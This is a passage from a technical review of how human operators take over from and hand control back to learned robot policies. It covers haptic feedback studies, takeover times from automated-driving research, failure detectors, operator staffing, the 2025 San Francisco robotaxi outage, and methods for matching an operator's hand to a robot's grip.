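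All 32 operators ranked the vibrating glove above the sounds, and 18 ranked it best of the four conditions. The glove made no detectable difference to their performance. The median time was 55.6 seconds with video alone and 57.6 with the glove, and two of 32 attempts failed in each case. Operators also did not detectably change their grip in the second after a vibration. Only 19 of the 32 were faster in the condition they ranked most effective than in the one they ranked lowest, which is little better than chance.

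The glove may still have helped despite these results. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 45% or more in completion time, and practice alone roughly halved the time for the harder task. The partners could talk to each other, which may have replaced some of the information from touch. The robots' sensors also missed contacts with the wrists, forearms and backs of the hands, which made up 29% of the contact time.

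Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ViHaTeleop*, found slightly more encouraging results with a robot hand whose fingertips drove small vibrating rings on the operator's fingers. Nine people tried six tasks, such as moving an egg and putting a peg in a hole. Vibration raised the success rate in every task, and the average from 46% to 56%, but the difference was not significant in any single task. With vibration, people finished two tasks faster and four more slowly. Passing a bottle from one robot hand to the other took 30.4 seconds with vibration and 21.6 without. These times count only successful attempts, so they leave out quick failures, which were more common without vibration.

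Participants in *ViHaTeleop* also said they could tell more clearly when the hand touched something. Their rating on a five-point scale rose from 3.0 to 4.2 with the real robot and from 2.8 to 4.7 in simulation. They stood beside the real robot but saw the simulated tasks from a fixed viewpoint on a monitor, so the larger gain in simulation suggests that touch feedback helps more when the view is poor. *The Effects of Force Feedback on Surgical Task Performance* similarly found a smaller benefit when surgeons had visual information about depth.

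### Cheaper ways to convey or limit force

Vibration, sound and visual displays convey force to the operator without pushing their hand back. These signals can still arrive late, but they avoid the unstable loop in which delayed force feedback can make the robot's hand bounce off a table.

*The Benefits of Haptic Feedback in Telesurgery and other Teleoperation Systems* finds that vibration has an effect of 0.21 on task performance, about a third of the effect of true force feedback, but that it does prevent people from pressing much too hard. *Can you feel the force just right?* reports a similar benefit from vibrating handles on ordinary keyhole instruments. A vibration that grew steadily with the force worked best. Novices improved in all tasks, but experienced surgeons improved only in the more advanced ones. As in Graves and colleagues' experiment, people's opinion of the device did not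 predict how much it helped them.

A visual display, such as a bar that turns red as the grip tightens, is easy to add to the video, but it only helps if the operator is looking at it. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (Huang, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026), participants held a slippery container in one simulated gripper while picking up fragile cubes with the other. Many did not notice the container slipping while they watched the cubes. The study compared visual cues with continuous touch signals and with a wristband that squeezed once to confirm a firm grip and buzzed to warn of a slip or excessive force. All the methods performed about equally well in one-handed tasks, but the wristband gave the best performance and the lowest workload in two-handed ones.

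This supports the argument in *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* that the information a signal conveys matters more than the type of device. An operator often needs to know that the grip is failing rather than the exact force on each finger. But Huang and colleagues' simulator always had access to the true forces and contact points. On a real robot, software would have to infer a slip from imperfect sensors, and operators would learn to ignore the buzz if false warnings were frequent.

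Local compliance, in which the robot's arm gives way when it meets resistance, limits the force without informing the operator. Suppose a late command drives the hand 2 cm too far into a cupboard door. An arm with a stiffness of 5,000 N per metre would press with 100 N, but one with a stiffness of 300 N per metre would press with only 6 N. The arm gives way at once because its response doesn't depend on the network. If the force signal had to go to the operator first, a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds would mean that a hand moving at 20 cm a second travelled another 6 cm before a correction could take effect, even if the operator reacted instantly.

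But a soft arm is less precise. At a stiffness of 300 N per metre, a 1.5 kg pan would pull it down by 5 cm unless the controller allowed for the weight. And because the arm gives way on contact, an operator with a poor view may keep pushing against an obstacle without noticing it. Compliance therefore works best with a cue that signals contact.

### Which overrides need a sense of touch

An operator who stops the robot or tells it which cupboard to open doesn't need force feedback, because the robot's own controllers manage the contact. Someone steering the robot's empty hand through open space doesn't need it either. Force feedback matters most in direct teleoperation when the operator can't see the contact well and too much force would do damage, such as when easing a jammed drawer, pushing a plug into a socket behind a sofa or holding the arm of someone who is getting up. In surgery, force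 feedback had its largest effect on force (g = 1.72) when surgeons threaded catheters through blood vessels, where they can't see the contact directly.

Over a link with a delay of 10 or 20 ms, true force feedback can help an operator who has practised with it do these tasks more gently. At 100 ms or more, surfaces feel too soft and the hand feels too heavy for the feedback to be a good guide. Vibration with a compliant arm is a better choice at those delays, although nobody has yet shown that vibration helps people take over from a humanoid's failing policy and recover the task. An operator who takes over while the robot is holding something must also match its grip with an empty hand, and a vibrating glove does not make that much easier.

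For the slipping pan, a touch cue would be most useful before the operator takes control, because they can feel a buzz on the wrist even while looking at another part of the kitchen. But if the robot's fingers can detect the slip well enough to trigger that buzz, the robot can use the same signal to tighten its grip.

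## Whether a person who was not in control can take over in time

Fast links, wide camera views and touch cues save an operator tenths of a second, but someone who was not controlling the robot when it went wrong may need several seconds to take over. How long they need depends largely on what they were doing. A watching operator follows the robot's work and has to spot the failure without help. An on-call operator does something else, such as helping another robot, until an alert arrives, and then has to find out what is happening. If the alert comes late, the time available can run out before the on-call operator knows there is a problem.

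### Why people lose track of a machine that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers of industrial plants considered people unreliable, so they automated whatever they could. That left operators watching the machine in case it failed and doing the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

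People are bad at watching for events that rarely happen. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer moving round a dial for occasional double steps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour if very little happens.

Operators also lose skill when they don't practice. Someone who has not controlled a process for months makes clumsy corrections, has to wait for the result of each one, and can't easily tell whether a bad result comes from the fault or from their own last command. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over a robot to catch a slipping pan doesn't have that time. She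 concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators hardly ever step in.

An on-call operator who serves many robots may avoid part of this problem. If the operator serves 200 robots and each needs help once a week, they handle 200 calls a week and stay in practice. But they know much less about what any one robot was doing before the call.

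The engineer Mica Endsley explained the problem as a loss of situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with a computer adviser, which then failed. Those with poor awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to passivity, since people absorb less from information they only monitor than from information they have to act on. Giving people more control over the decisions reduced the loss.

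A humanoid's operator could stay involved in the same way, for example by choosing the robot's next action every minute or so. That would keep their mind on the work, but each robot would take up most of one person's attention. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the general difficulty the automation conundrum, meaning that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to know enough to take over.

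### Takeover times in automated cars

Most of the measurements come from car drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers who had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals when they had to take over. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to first steer, brake or press a button, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

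Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much these averages differed between conditions, not how much individual drivers differed. Two of the experiments they cite give an idea of the variation between drivers. When people had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, they took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. When a countdown gave them a full minute, they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

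The minute-long countdown also shows that people take longer to take over when they have more time. They check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. An average takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to.

Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing and on the type of alert. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the average was 2.15 seconds for a driver who was doing a visual task with nothing in their hands when a sound alerted them to an urgent situation. The estimate fell to 1.62 seconds if the driver was supposed to be watching the road and rose to 2.71 seconds if they were holding a phone or tablet. In the few studies that compared alerts directly, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert.

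A real operator would probably take over more slowly than the laboratory averages suggest. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, and most of the experiments tested people more than once. A humanoid's operator might be facing a serious failure for the first time in months. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody could get hurt.

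Even with frequent practice, people can still be slow to take over when nothing seems urgent. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people drove at a simulated 70 mph and received a request to take over every 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond.

Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. According to research cited by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), drivers who have been looking elsewhere need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. A driver who steers after 2.7 seconds may therefore be in control for several seconds without knowing what is around the car. Some studies in Zhang and colleagues' review found that quick responses were themselves dangerous because drivers braked or steered too hard. A robot's operator could similarly take the controls within two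 seconds and pull the pan towards a person they haven't yet seen.

### Takeover times of remote drivers

A remote driver starts with less information than someone in the vehicle. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) treats this disadvantage as inevitable and tests ways to reduce it. Adding a rear view to the front camera view reduced people's awareness. In another experiment, people decided faster and more accurately when they watched 360-degree video in a headset than on a screen.

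*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) compared how quickly remote drivers responded on a real route when they were watching the drive and when they were on call. A 40-tonne truck drove itself between a logistics company and the Nissan factory in north-east England, with a safety driver on board. At certain points it needed a remote driver to approve its next move or take the controls. Remote drivers who had been watching took 2.9 seconds on average to make their first movement or spoken response, while those who had been reading on a hand-held tablet took 8.2 seconds. Reading also delayed decisions about whether to proceed by 4.2 seconds.

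The difference of 5.3 seconds is about four times what Zhang and colleagues found for drivers who were holding a device. This may be partly because the truck stopped before it handed over control, so a remote driver had little reason to rush. On-call operators may be able to respond in less than 8.2 seconds, but they could take that long if the alert doesn't seem urgent.

### The chance of running out of time

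An average takeover time that fits the budget is not enough, because the slow responses cause the accidents. Takeover times have a long tail of these, so a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable model. The chance that the takeover time T exceeds the budget B is then

P(T > B) = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ), with σ² = ln(1 + c²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

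Here m is the average time, c is the standard deviation divided by the average, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. c was 0.28 in the stop-sign experiment and 0.47 in the countdown experiment. The table uses an assumed c of 0.4 and the two average times from the truck study.

| Time available | Watching (average 2.9 s) | Reading (average 8.2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 39% too late | 99% too late |
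| 5 s | 6% | 86% |
| 10 s | Under 0.1% | 24% |
| 20 s | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

If five seconds are available and the robot takes two of them to put the pan down, the operator has three seconds to take over, and the chance that a watching operator will be late rises from 6% to 39%.

The smallest figures are too optimistic because the model assumes that everyone responds eventually. If the operator has fallen asleep or left the desk in 2% of cases, the chance of failure is at least 2%, however much time is allowed. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn against using their averages to estimate the likelihood of a crash. A company that wants to rely on operators for safety would have to count unanswered alerts as well as time the answered ones.

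### How well people correct a learned policy

Reaching the controls in time helps only if the operator does better than the policy would have. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks. They watched it from two camera angles and could take over at any time with a hand controller.

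To judge these takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with a value function, V*. This function estimates how close the robot is to success from any state s, allowing for the moves it still has to make. The robot's progress over the last k steps is

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Participants tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled or turned negative. The robot's action at that moment was hardly worse than its actions when they left it alone, so people seem to respond to a stretch of poor progress rather than to a single bad move. The study's instructions may have encouraged this pattern, since participants were asked to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

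Waiting for the robot to stall before a person takes over works when a gripper keeps missing a handle, since little is lost in the meantime. It works badly when a frying pan slips on the way to the sink, because the robot still makes steady progress. A robot that is about to pour bleach into the wrong bucket also does not stall before the harm is done.

The corrections did not always help. In 51.8 to 69.9% of them, the person's action had a higher value than the action the robot would have taken. In 30.1% of the periods under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person took over.

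People also did worse in takeovers than in planned demonstrations, in which they performed the task from the start. After an action in a takeover, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best possible action, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations. Both figures depend on how the reference policy rates actions. If it had learned to grasp an object from the left, it might rate a sensible approach from the right too low, and Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences in strategy were common.

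The participants could move the gripper but not rotate it, and nothing they did could hurt anyone. An operator of a real robot would have better reasons to concentrate but also more ways to make mistakes. The results are still a reason not to assume that a human command is better than the policy's just because a person gave it.

### Stepping in late

Operators sometimes see a problem and wait. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model this as tolerance for accumulated error. Each action a in a state s has a cost c*(s, a), which measures how bad the operator thinks it is. The operator steps in when the total over a recent window of w steps exceeds a threshold α:

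Σ c*(s_i, a_i) > α, summed from i = t − w to t

An attentive operator has a low threshold. Distraction raises it, and so does trust in a policy that has usually recovered by itself. Suppose the robot makes a steady error of 0.1 per step and the operator considers the last 30 steps. An operator with a threshold of 2.5 intervenes at the 26th step, but one with a threshold of 4 never does, because the errors over 30 steps never add up to much more than 3. The model therefore predicts that a trusting operator may miss a slow drift, even though a single large error would make them act at once.

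In the driving simulations, people supervised a policy and rated how late they had stepped in, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The delays arose naturally, sometimes because people failed to react in time and sometimes because they waited to see whether the drifting car would correct itself.

Late interventions also make worse training data. The policy learns how to escape from a near-crash but not how to avoid getting into one. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data from early, average and late interventions. With late interventions, its runs ended prematurely about three times as often as with early ones. A computer program acted as the expert because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control, so the test did not measure how late people would intervene.

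Training a robot with information about how late each intervention was can recover part of the loss. The researchers used this information to estimate which earlier actions had led to trouble, then trained the policy to avoid them. In simulated motorway driving, 85% of runs ended in a crash or off the road with an ordinary method, compared with 34% with this one, although the cars drove slightly more slowly. At a junction, the share fell only from 45% to 40%. If a company trains its robots on interventions without recording how late they came, its operators' inattention may lead to more failures later.

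### Robots that call for help

An operator does not have to watch a robot that can detect when it is about to fail and raise an alarm. A failure detector calculates a score from the policy's observations or actions and raises the alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors compare several policies trained on slightly different data and treat disagreement as a sign that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. Others measure how much the current image differs from those in the training data.

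Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combined two other signals. A policy that works in action chunks makes overlapping predictions, so one detector checks whether successive predictions agree where they overlap. Erratic behaviour produces large disagreements. A robot can also be consistently wrong, so a vision-language model checks the video for whether the task is advancing. Together, the two found 18% more failures than either did alone.

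Developers can set the threshold without collecting failures. Suppose they record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and set the threshold at the second-highest of those 50 scores. The chance that a new successful run exceeds it is then at most 2 in 51, or about 4%. This guarantee holds only if the new run resembles the recorded ones, and it does not limit how many failures the detector will miss.

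When failures are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at one in 100. A detector that catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 4% of successful tasks will send about two genuine alarms and eight false ones a day. If the policy improves until it fails at one task in 1,000, there will still be about eight false alarms a day, but only one genuine alarm every five or six days. Operators would soon learn to expect nothing wrong when an alarm sounds, which is another example of Endsley's conundrum.

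Teegavarapu and colleagues studied a related problem, predicting when people would intervene. They based a rule on their finding about stalled progress and tested it on data they had held back. The rule missed 39% of interventions, and when it predicted one, it was wrong 82.5% of the time. This was still about twice as accurate as random guessing. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real problems that a participant chose to tolerate. But the rule relied on a reference value function, which a robot doing a new task would not have.

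The third requirement for a detector is enough warning time. If an operator needs 8.2 seconds, the equipment adds half a second and the movement takes two seconds, the operator needs nearly 11 seconds' warning on average. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but shortens the warning. If the score climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the ten seconds before a failure, an alarm at 0.5 gives five seconds' warning and an alarm at 0.8 gives two.

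An operator would rarely get 11 seconds of warning before a failure in a kitchen. But a robot can give the operator more time by first making itself safe, as the truck in England did by stopping.

### How many robots one operator can serve

When one on-call operator serves several robots, two of them may need that person at once. Suppose each robot needs a person for two minutes in every hour, so that the chance of its needing one at any given moment is p = 1/30. If the robots' problems are unrelated, the chance that at least two of N robots need help at the same moment is

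P = 1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

If each of N robots is in trouble with probability p, independently of the others, a robot that calls for help will find the operator already busy with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1), because one other robot in trouble is enough to occupy the operator.

| Robots per operator | Two or more need help at once | A new call finds the operator busy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 13% |
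| 10 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 20 | 14% | 47% |

With ten robots, about a quarter of calls for help would have to wait, even if calls overlapped only 4% of the time and a manager thought the operator underworked. If every call takes two minutes, those waits would average one minute. That delay is acceptable when a robot is stopped at a closed door, but not when it must be rescued within seconds.

Robots wait less for help when operators share the work. If two operators serve 20 robots together, both are busy for 13% of new calls, half the rate when one operator serves ten robots. This is one advantage of a large remote centre over an operator who looks after a few nearby homes.

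All of these figures assume that one robot's trouble doesn't make another's more likely. Under that assumption, the chance that ten robots all need help at the same moment is about one in 590 trillion, but the calculation doesn't hold if a single event can affect all ten.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote operator to confirm that this is right, a precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up and the delayed answers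 added to the congestion.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the results more fully in its report of a hearing held the following March. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them.

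The number of operators explains only part of the delay. Waymo later said it had roughly 70 operators on duty. If 1,500 cars had each sent one question at the same moment, and all 70 operators had spent ten seconds on each answer, the last car would have waited about three and a half minutes. Real questions may have taken longer to answer, and those operators also served other cities, but some of the delay must have had other causes.

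Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system presents each car as a separate problem, because an operator could give a car the right answer and it would still be unable to move while another car blocked it.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Some cars that needed an operator because of the power cut may therefore have been unable to reach one, and adding staff would not have helped those cars.

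Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the software determined when a car requested confirmation. Its rule produced a manageable number of requests in a small power cut but far too many in a large one.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of operators to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city can't estimate how long the backlog would be after an earthquake.

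Some problems would make many household robots need operators at once. A faulty software update could give every robot the same weakness on the same morning. A power cut at dinnertime could switch off the lights and home networks in thousands of homes while robots were holding hot pans. A company that staffed for the average number of calls would have too few operators at such times.

Waymo has responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of questions, but it also removes a human check in conditions where other drivers behave unpredictably. The company told the hearing that it had also created a triage system to prioritise problems. Operators of household robots would need one too, so that they can help a robot losing its grip on a hot pan before one that can't fold a shirt.

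## What happens when control passes between policy and person

Suppose the operator notices in time that the pan is slipping and presses a pedal to take over. The robot's fingers are closed around the handle, but the operator's hand is empty and probably half open. If the system maps the operator's hand pose directly onto the robot's hand, the first command opens the robot's fingers.

### A command jump in one finger joint

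For example, the policy might command one finger joint to bend to 60°, where 0° is straight, while the handle stops it at 50°. Under the PD rule, this 10° gap produces the grip force. If control then switches directly to an operator whose finger is at 15°, the command drops from 60° to 15°. The gap is now 35° in the opening direction, so the motor pulls the finger open 3.5 times as hard as it had been closing it.

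Limiting how fast the commands change does not keep the hand from losing its grip. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let a joint command change by at most 10° per frame, at 30 frames a second. The 45° jump then takes five frames, or 0.17 seconds, but the command is down to 50° after the first frame, and the finger no longer presses on the handle.

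A relative mapping avoids the jump by copying only the operator's movement since the takeover. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) gives this formula for a robot hand:

q_cmd(t) = q_robot(t₀) + R(g_t) − R(g_t₀)

Here t₀ is the moment of takeover, g is the reading from the operator's glove, and R is the program that converts it into robot joint angles. The first command equals the robot's current pose, which in the example is the measured 50°. The finger therefore doesn't spring open, but the 10° gap between the commanded and measured angles disappears, and the grip goes slack until the operator squeezes. Starting from the last command, 60°, would keep the grip. *EGOWILD2DEX* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) anchors the robot's commands in this way.

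The table compares these methods with a two-second blend from the policy's last command to the operator's live one. It assumes the operator bends their finger another 5° during the first second.

| Method | Command at the switch | Command after 1 s | Effect on the grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct switch | 15° | 20° | Opens at once |
| Relative to the measured angle | 50° | 55° | Goes slack, then recovers half its force |
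| Relative to the last command | 60° | 65° | Tightens |
| Blend over 2 s | 60° | 40° | Opens within about half a second |

Blending removes the jump but leaves the mismatch that caused it. If the operator's hand is still nearly open, the robot's grip opens more gradually, but it still drops the pan.

### Testing a relative mapping

*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a relative mapping on a robot with two arms and two hands, each with 21 joints. The operator takes over with a foot pedal and wears gloves that measure the fingers. A virtual-reality controller on the back of each glove tracks the wrist.

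At the moment of takeover, the software records the vectors from wrist to fingertips and from thumb to fingertips, for both the operator's hand and the robot's. It then keeps searching for the robot hand pose in which these vectors have changed by the same amount as the operator's:

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)

If the operator's hand stays still, so does the robot's. The search gives more weight to the distance between thumb and fingers as the operator starts to pinch. It also avoids collisions between parts of the hand and penalises sudden changes in joint angle.

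The arms use shared control. The software measures the velocity of the operator's wrist over the last 0.04 seconds, smooths it and adds a small displacement to the policy's target:

p_target = p_policy + g v_human Δt

Here g is a gain and Δt the length of a control step. When the wrist stops moving, the added displacement fades to zero.

In the first experiment, operators made the robot grasp a drill or a bread clip, let the policy run, and took over three times during each run. Each combination of task and method had ten runs, and so 30 takeover attempts. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. With the relative mapping, the robot kept its grasp in nearly every attempt, and the only failure with the bread clip came from the operator's movement after a successful takeover.

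Li and colleagues measured the jump as the combined change in the hand's joint commands from one control step to the next. They found that the relative mapping reduced it by 99.8% for the bread clip, where the open hand made the mismatch large, and by 99.0% for the drill. This is convincing evidence that the method removes the jump. But only two operators took part, and they set up the grasp themselves and chose when to take over, so the results don't show how a surprised operator would perform.

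The second experiment began with the operator already in control, to test how well people could handle objects after a takeover. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, operators averaged 42.8 seconds with the relative mapping and 52.9 seconds with direct teleoperation. They retried a grasp once with the relative mapping and eight times without it.

If the paper's ± figures are standard deviations, chance would produce a time difference this large about 6% of the time. Most of the gain came from one operator, whose time fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds, while the other's fell from 43.9 to 40.0.

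The relative mapping did worse in one respect. Operators pressed the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 under direct teleoperation. Two failures could easily be chance, but Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that the fingers respond slightly differently under the relative mapping, and that operators, who couldn't feel the trigger, sometimes needed a moment to adapt.

A relative mapping also keeps the original mismatch for as long as the operator stays in control. In the one-joint example, 15° on the operator's finger corresponds to 60° on the robot's. To straighten the robot's finger, the operator would have to bend their own finger 45° backwards. Since they can't do that, they would have to release control, move their hand to a better position and take over again. This interruption is minor when the robot is sorting parts, but it becomes a serious problem when the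 robot is holding something hot.

### Aligning the operator first

Another solution is to match the operator's pose to the robot's before switching. *ROVE* (2026), from the humanoid maker XPENG and three universities, describes a two-person procedure. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses the policy when a failure seems likely. The operator, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, then copies the humanoid's body and hand pose as closely as possible. When the operator is ready, the supervisor switches control, and a filter smooths out the remaining difference.

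The researchers cut the pause out of their recordings, so it doesn't harm the training data. But in a kitchen, a slipping pan would keep slipping during the pause.

Motorised controls can align themselves with the robot. In *I3L* (2026), the operator steers a robot arm by moving a smaller "leader" arm. While the policy is in control, the leader arm follows the robot, so it is already in a matching pose when the operator grasps it. This works for arms, but an ordinary glove can't move the operator's fingers to match a robot hand.

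Zhu and colleagues combine alignment with a rollback. Their system stores the last five seconds of the robot's positions. The operator picks a moment before the mistake, the robot returns to its pose at that moment, and a display shows the operator's hand next to the robot's so that the operator can match it. The system then blends the hand command over τ_b = 2 seconds:

q_cmd = (1 − α) q_hold + α q_operator, with α = min(s/τ_b, 1)

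Here s is the time since the switch and q_hold the policy's last command.

Rollback restores the robot's pose but not the state of the objects around it. The researchers could not use it for a task where the robot turned a marker pen in its hand, because moving the fingers back would not return the pen to its earlier position. Rollback also couldn't return a dropped pan to the robot's hand. The method suits laboratory training, where a failed attempt only wastes time.

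### What a two-second blend costs in an emergency

Suppose the operator's finger and the robot's are both at 60°, and the operator immediately squeezes to 80° to stop the pan slipping. With a two-second blend, the command reaches only 65° after half a second and 70° after one second, by which time a dropped pan would have hit the floor.

The blend also uses part of the time budget. If it has to finish before the operator can act effectively, the operator loses two seconds. In the earlier five-second example, losing two seconds raised a watching operator's chance of being late from 6% to 39%. The full two-second loss is the worst case, since a partly blended command may sometimes be enough.

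A blend can take less than two seconds if the poses nearly match. With a mismatch of 5°, blending over 0.2 seconds moves the command at only 25° a second, about the same speed as a 45° mismatch blended over two seconds. Designers could set the blend's duration according to the mismatch at takeover. A relative mapping needs no blend for position, so it is the better starting point for a rescue, even though it leaves an awkward offset.

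### Queued actions and momentum

A policy that outputs action chunks may still have movements queued when the operator takes over. Zhu and colleagues' policy carries out 25 frames, or 0.83 seconds of motion, before taking a new observation. If the takeover left that queue running, a hand moving at 20 cm a second could travel another 17 cm in the direction the operator was trying to stop it from going.

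The robot therefore has to delete the queue. In *HELP* (2026), which describes a system for supervising many robots, the robot's computer deletes old actions as soon as the takeover signal arrives. The robot then stays in standby until the command stream from the operator's headset has synchronised. A person on site can also force any robot into standby with a portable keyboard, without waiting for the remote operator to notice a problem.

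Deleting the queue doesn't stop a robot that is already moving. A relative mapping makes the commanded position continuous, but the commanded speed can still jump. If the robot's arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and the operator's hand is still, the first command is to stop instantly. Braking at 2 m/s², the arm still takes 0.25 seconds to stop and travels about 6 cm. Stopping it faster could throw hot oil out of the pan.

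Momentum matters even more when a humanoid is walking. In the pendulum model, the robot can stay up without stepping only if x + vT has not passed its toes, where x is how far its centre of mass is ahead of the ankle, v is its forward speed and T is a time constant set by the height of the centre of mass. If T is 0.30 seconds and the robot walks at half a metre a second, vT alone is 15 cm, which is past the toes if they reach 10 cm in front of the ankle. The robot has to take another step before it can stand still, so it would fall if the takeover froze every joint. The whole-body controller therefore has to keep control of the legs while the operator takes over the arms.

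### When the operator and the policy disagree

In a full takeover, the robot follows the operator's commands whenever they conflict with the policy's. In shared control, the result depends on how the system combines the two. If the operator pulls the pan left at 10 cm a second while the policy moves it right at the same speed, the pan stays where it is when the system gives both commands equal weight.

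Li and colleagues' system offers both a full takeover and a "copilot" mode, in which the policy stays in control and the operator makes small corrections. In copilot mode, corrections to the arm fade when the operator's wrist stops moving. If the policy is reaching for the wrong cup and the operator nudges the robot's hand towards the right one, the hand turns back once the operator stops, unless the view from the new position leads the policy to reach for the right cup.

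The policy can also undo a correction. If the operator moves the pan aside to keep it away from a child, the policy may treat the new position as an error and steer back towards the sink. It has no information about why the pan moved unless its cameras show the child and it has learned to avoid children.

Shared control works better when the operator and the policy control different things. *TEAR* (2026) mentions earlier work that assigns large movements to the operator and fine manipulation to the policy. The operator could then carry the pan to the worktop while the policy kept hold of it, and would not have to match the grip with an empty hand. But if the grip is failing, the policy that is losing the pan still controls the fingers.

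A policy can also start contributing commands again when the link is poor. The operator's console in *HELP* has a learned model that assists when commands from the headset are late or lost. This may continue a smooth movement through a short gap in commands, but an operator who has just stopped the robot from doing something dangerous needs to know when a model is supplying commands for them.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a mathematical rule for who should be in control, based on the expected cost of each choice. A person can take control from the machine without its agreement, but control goes back only if both agree. The rule also accounts for how readily the person overrides the machine. The cost advantage needed for an override is inversely proportional to this tendency, so someone with a value of 0.9 needs a third of the advantage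 that someone with a value of 0.3 does.

Giving the person the final say makes sense when the policy has just failed. But this can't work if the link breaks during a takeover, because the operator's decision can't reach the robot.

### Handing control back

At hand-back, the policy has to continue from a position the operator chose, so any plan it made before the takeover is out of date. On its robot arm, *I3L* discards pending plans at hand-back, as it does at takeover, and requests a new plan based on current camera images. The operator stays in control through a short release delay, and the robot then holds its position until the new plan arrives.

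*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed rules for takeover and hand-back, although the supervisor in its system, RoboHarness-Zero, is a model rather than a person. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, watches a robot policy work in a simulated kitchen. It can reword the policy's instruction or take over the robot by writing short programs. The times below are the system's step limits converted at 20 steps a second.

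| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before a takeover | Normally reword the instruction first; take over after two confirmed physical failures at the same step, or earlier after a drop, an unsafe motion or a wrong object |
| Time limit | 1.5 times the skill's typical duration, or 25 s if this is unknown |
| Early end | 7.5 s without progress, a drop or an unsafe motion |
| Extension | Up to 2.5 s at a time and 10 s in total, if the robot is carrying a securely held object to its destination |
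| Hand-back | Bring the target into view and within reach, keep hold of any object, repeat the instruction for the current step, then check progress after a short period |

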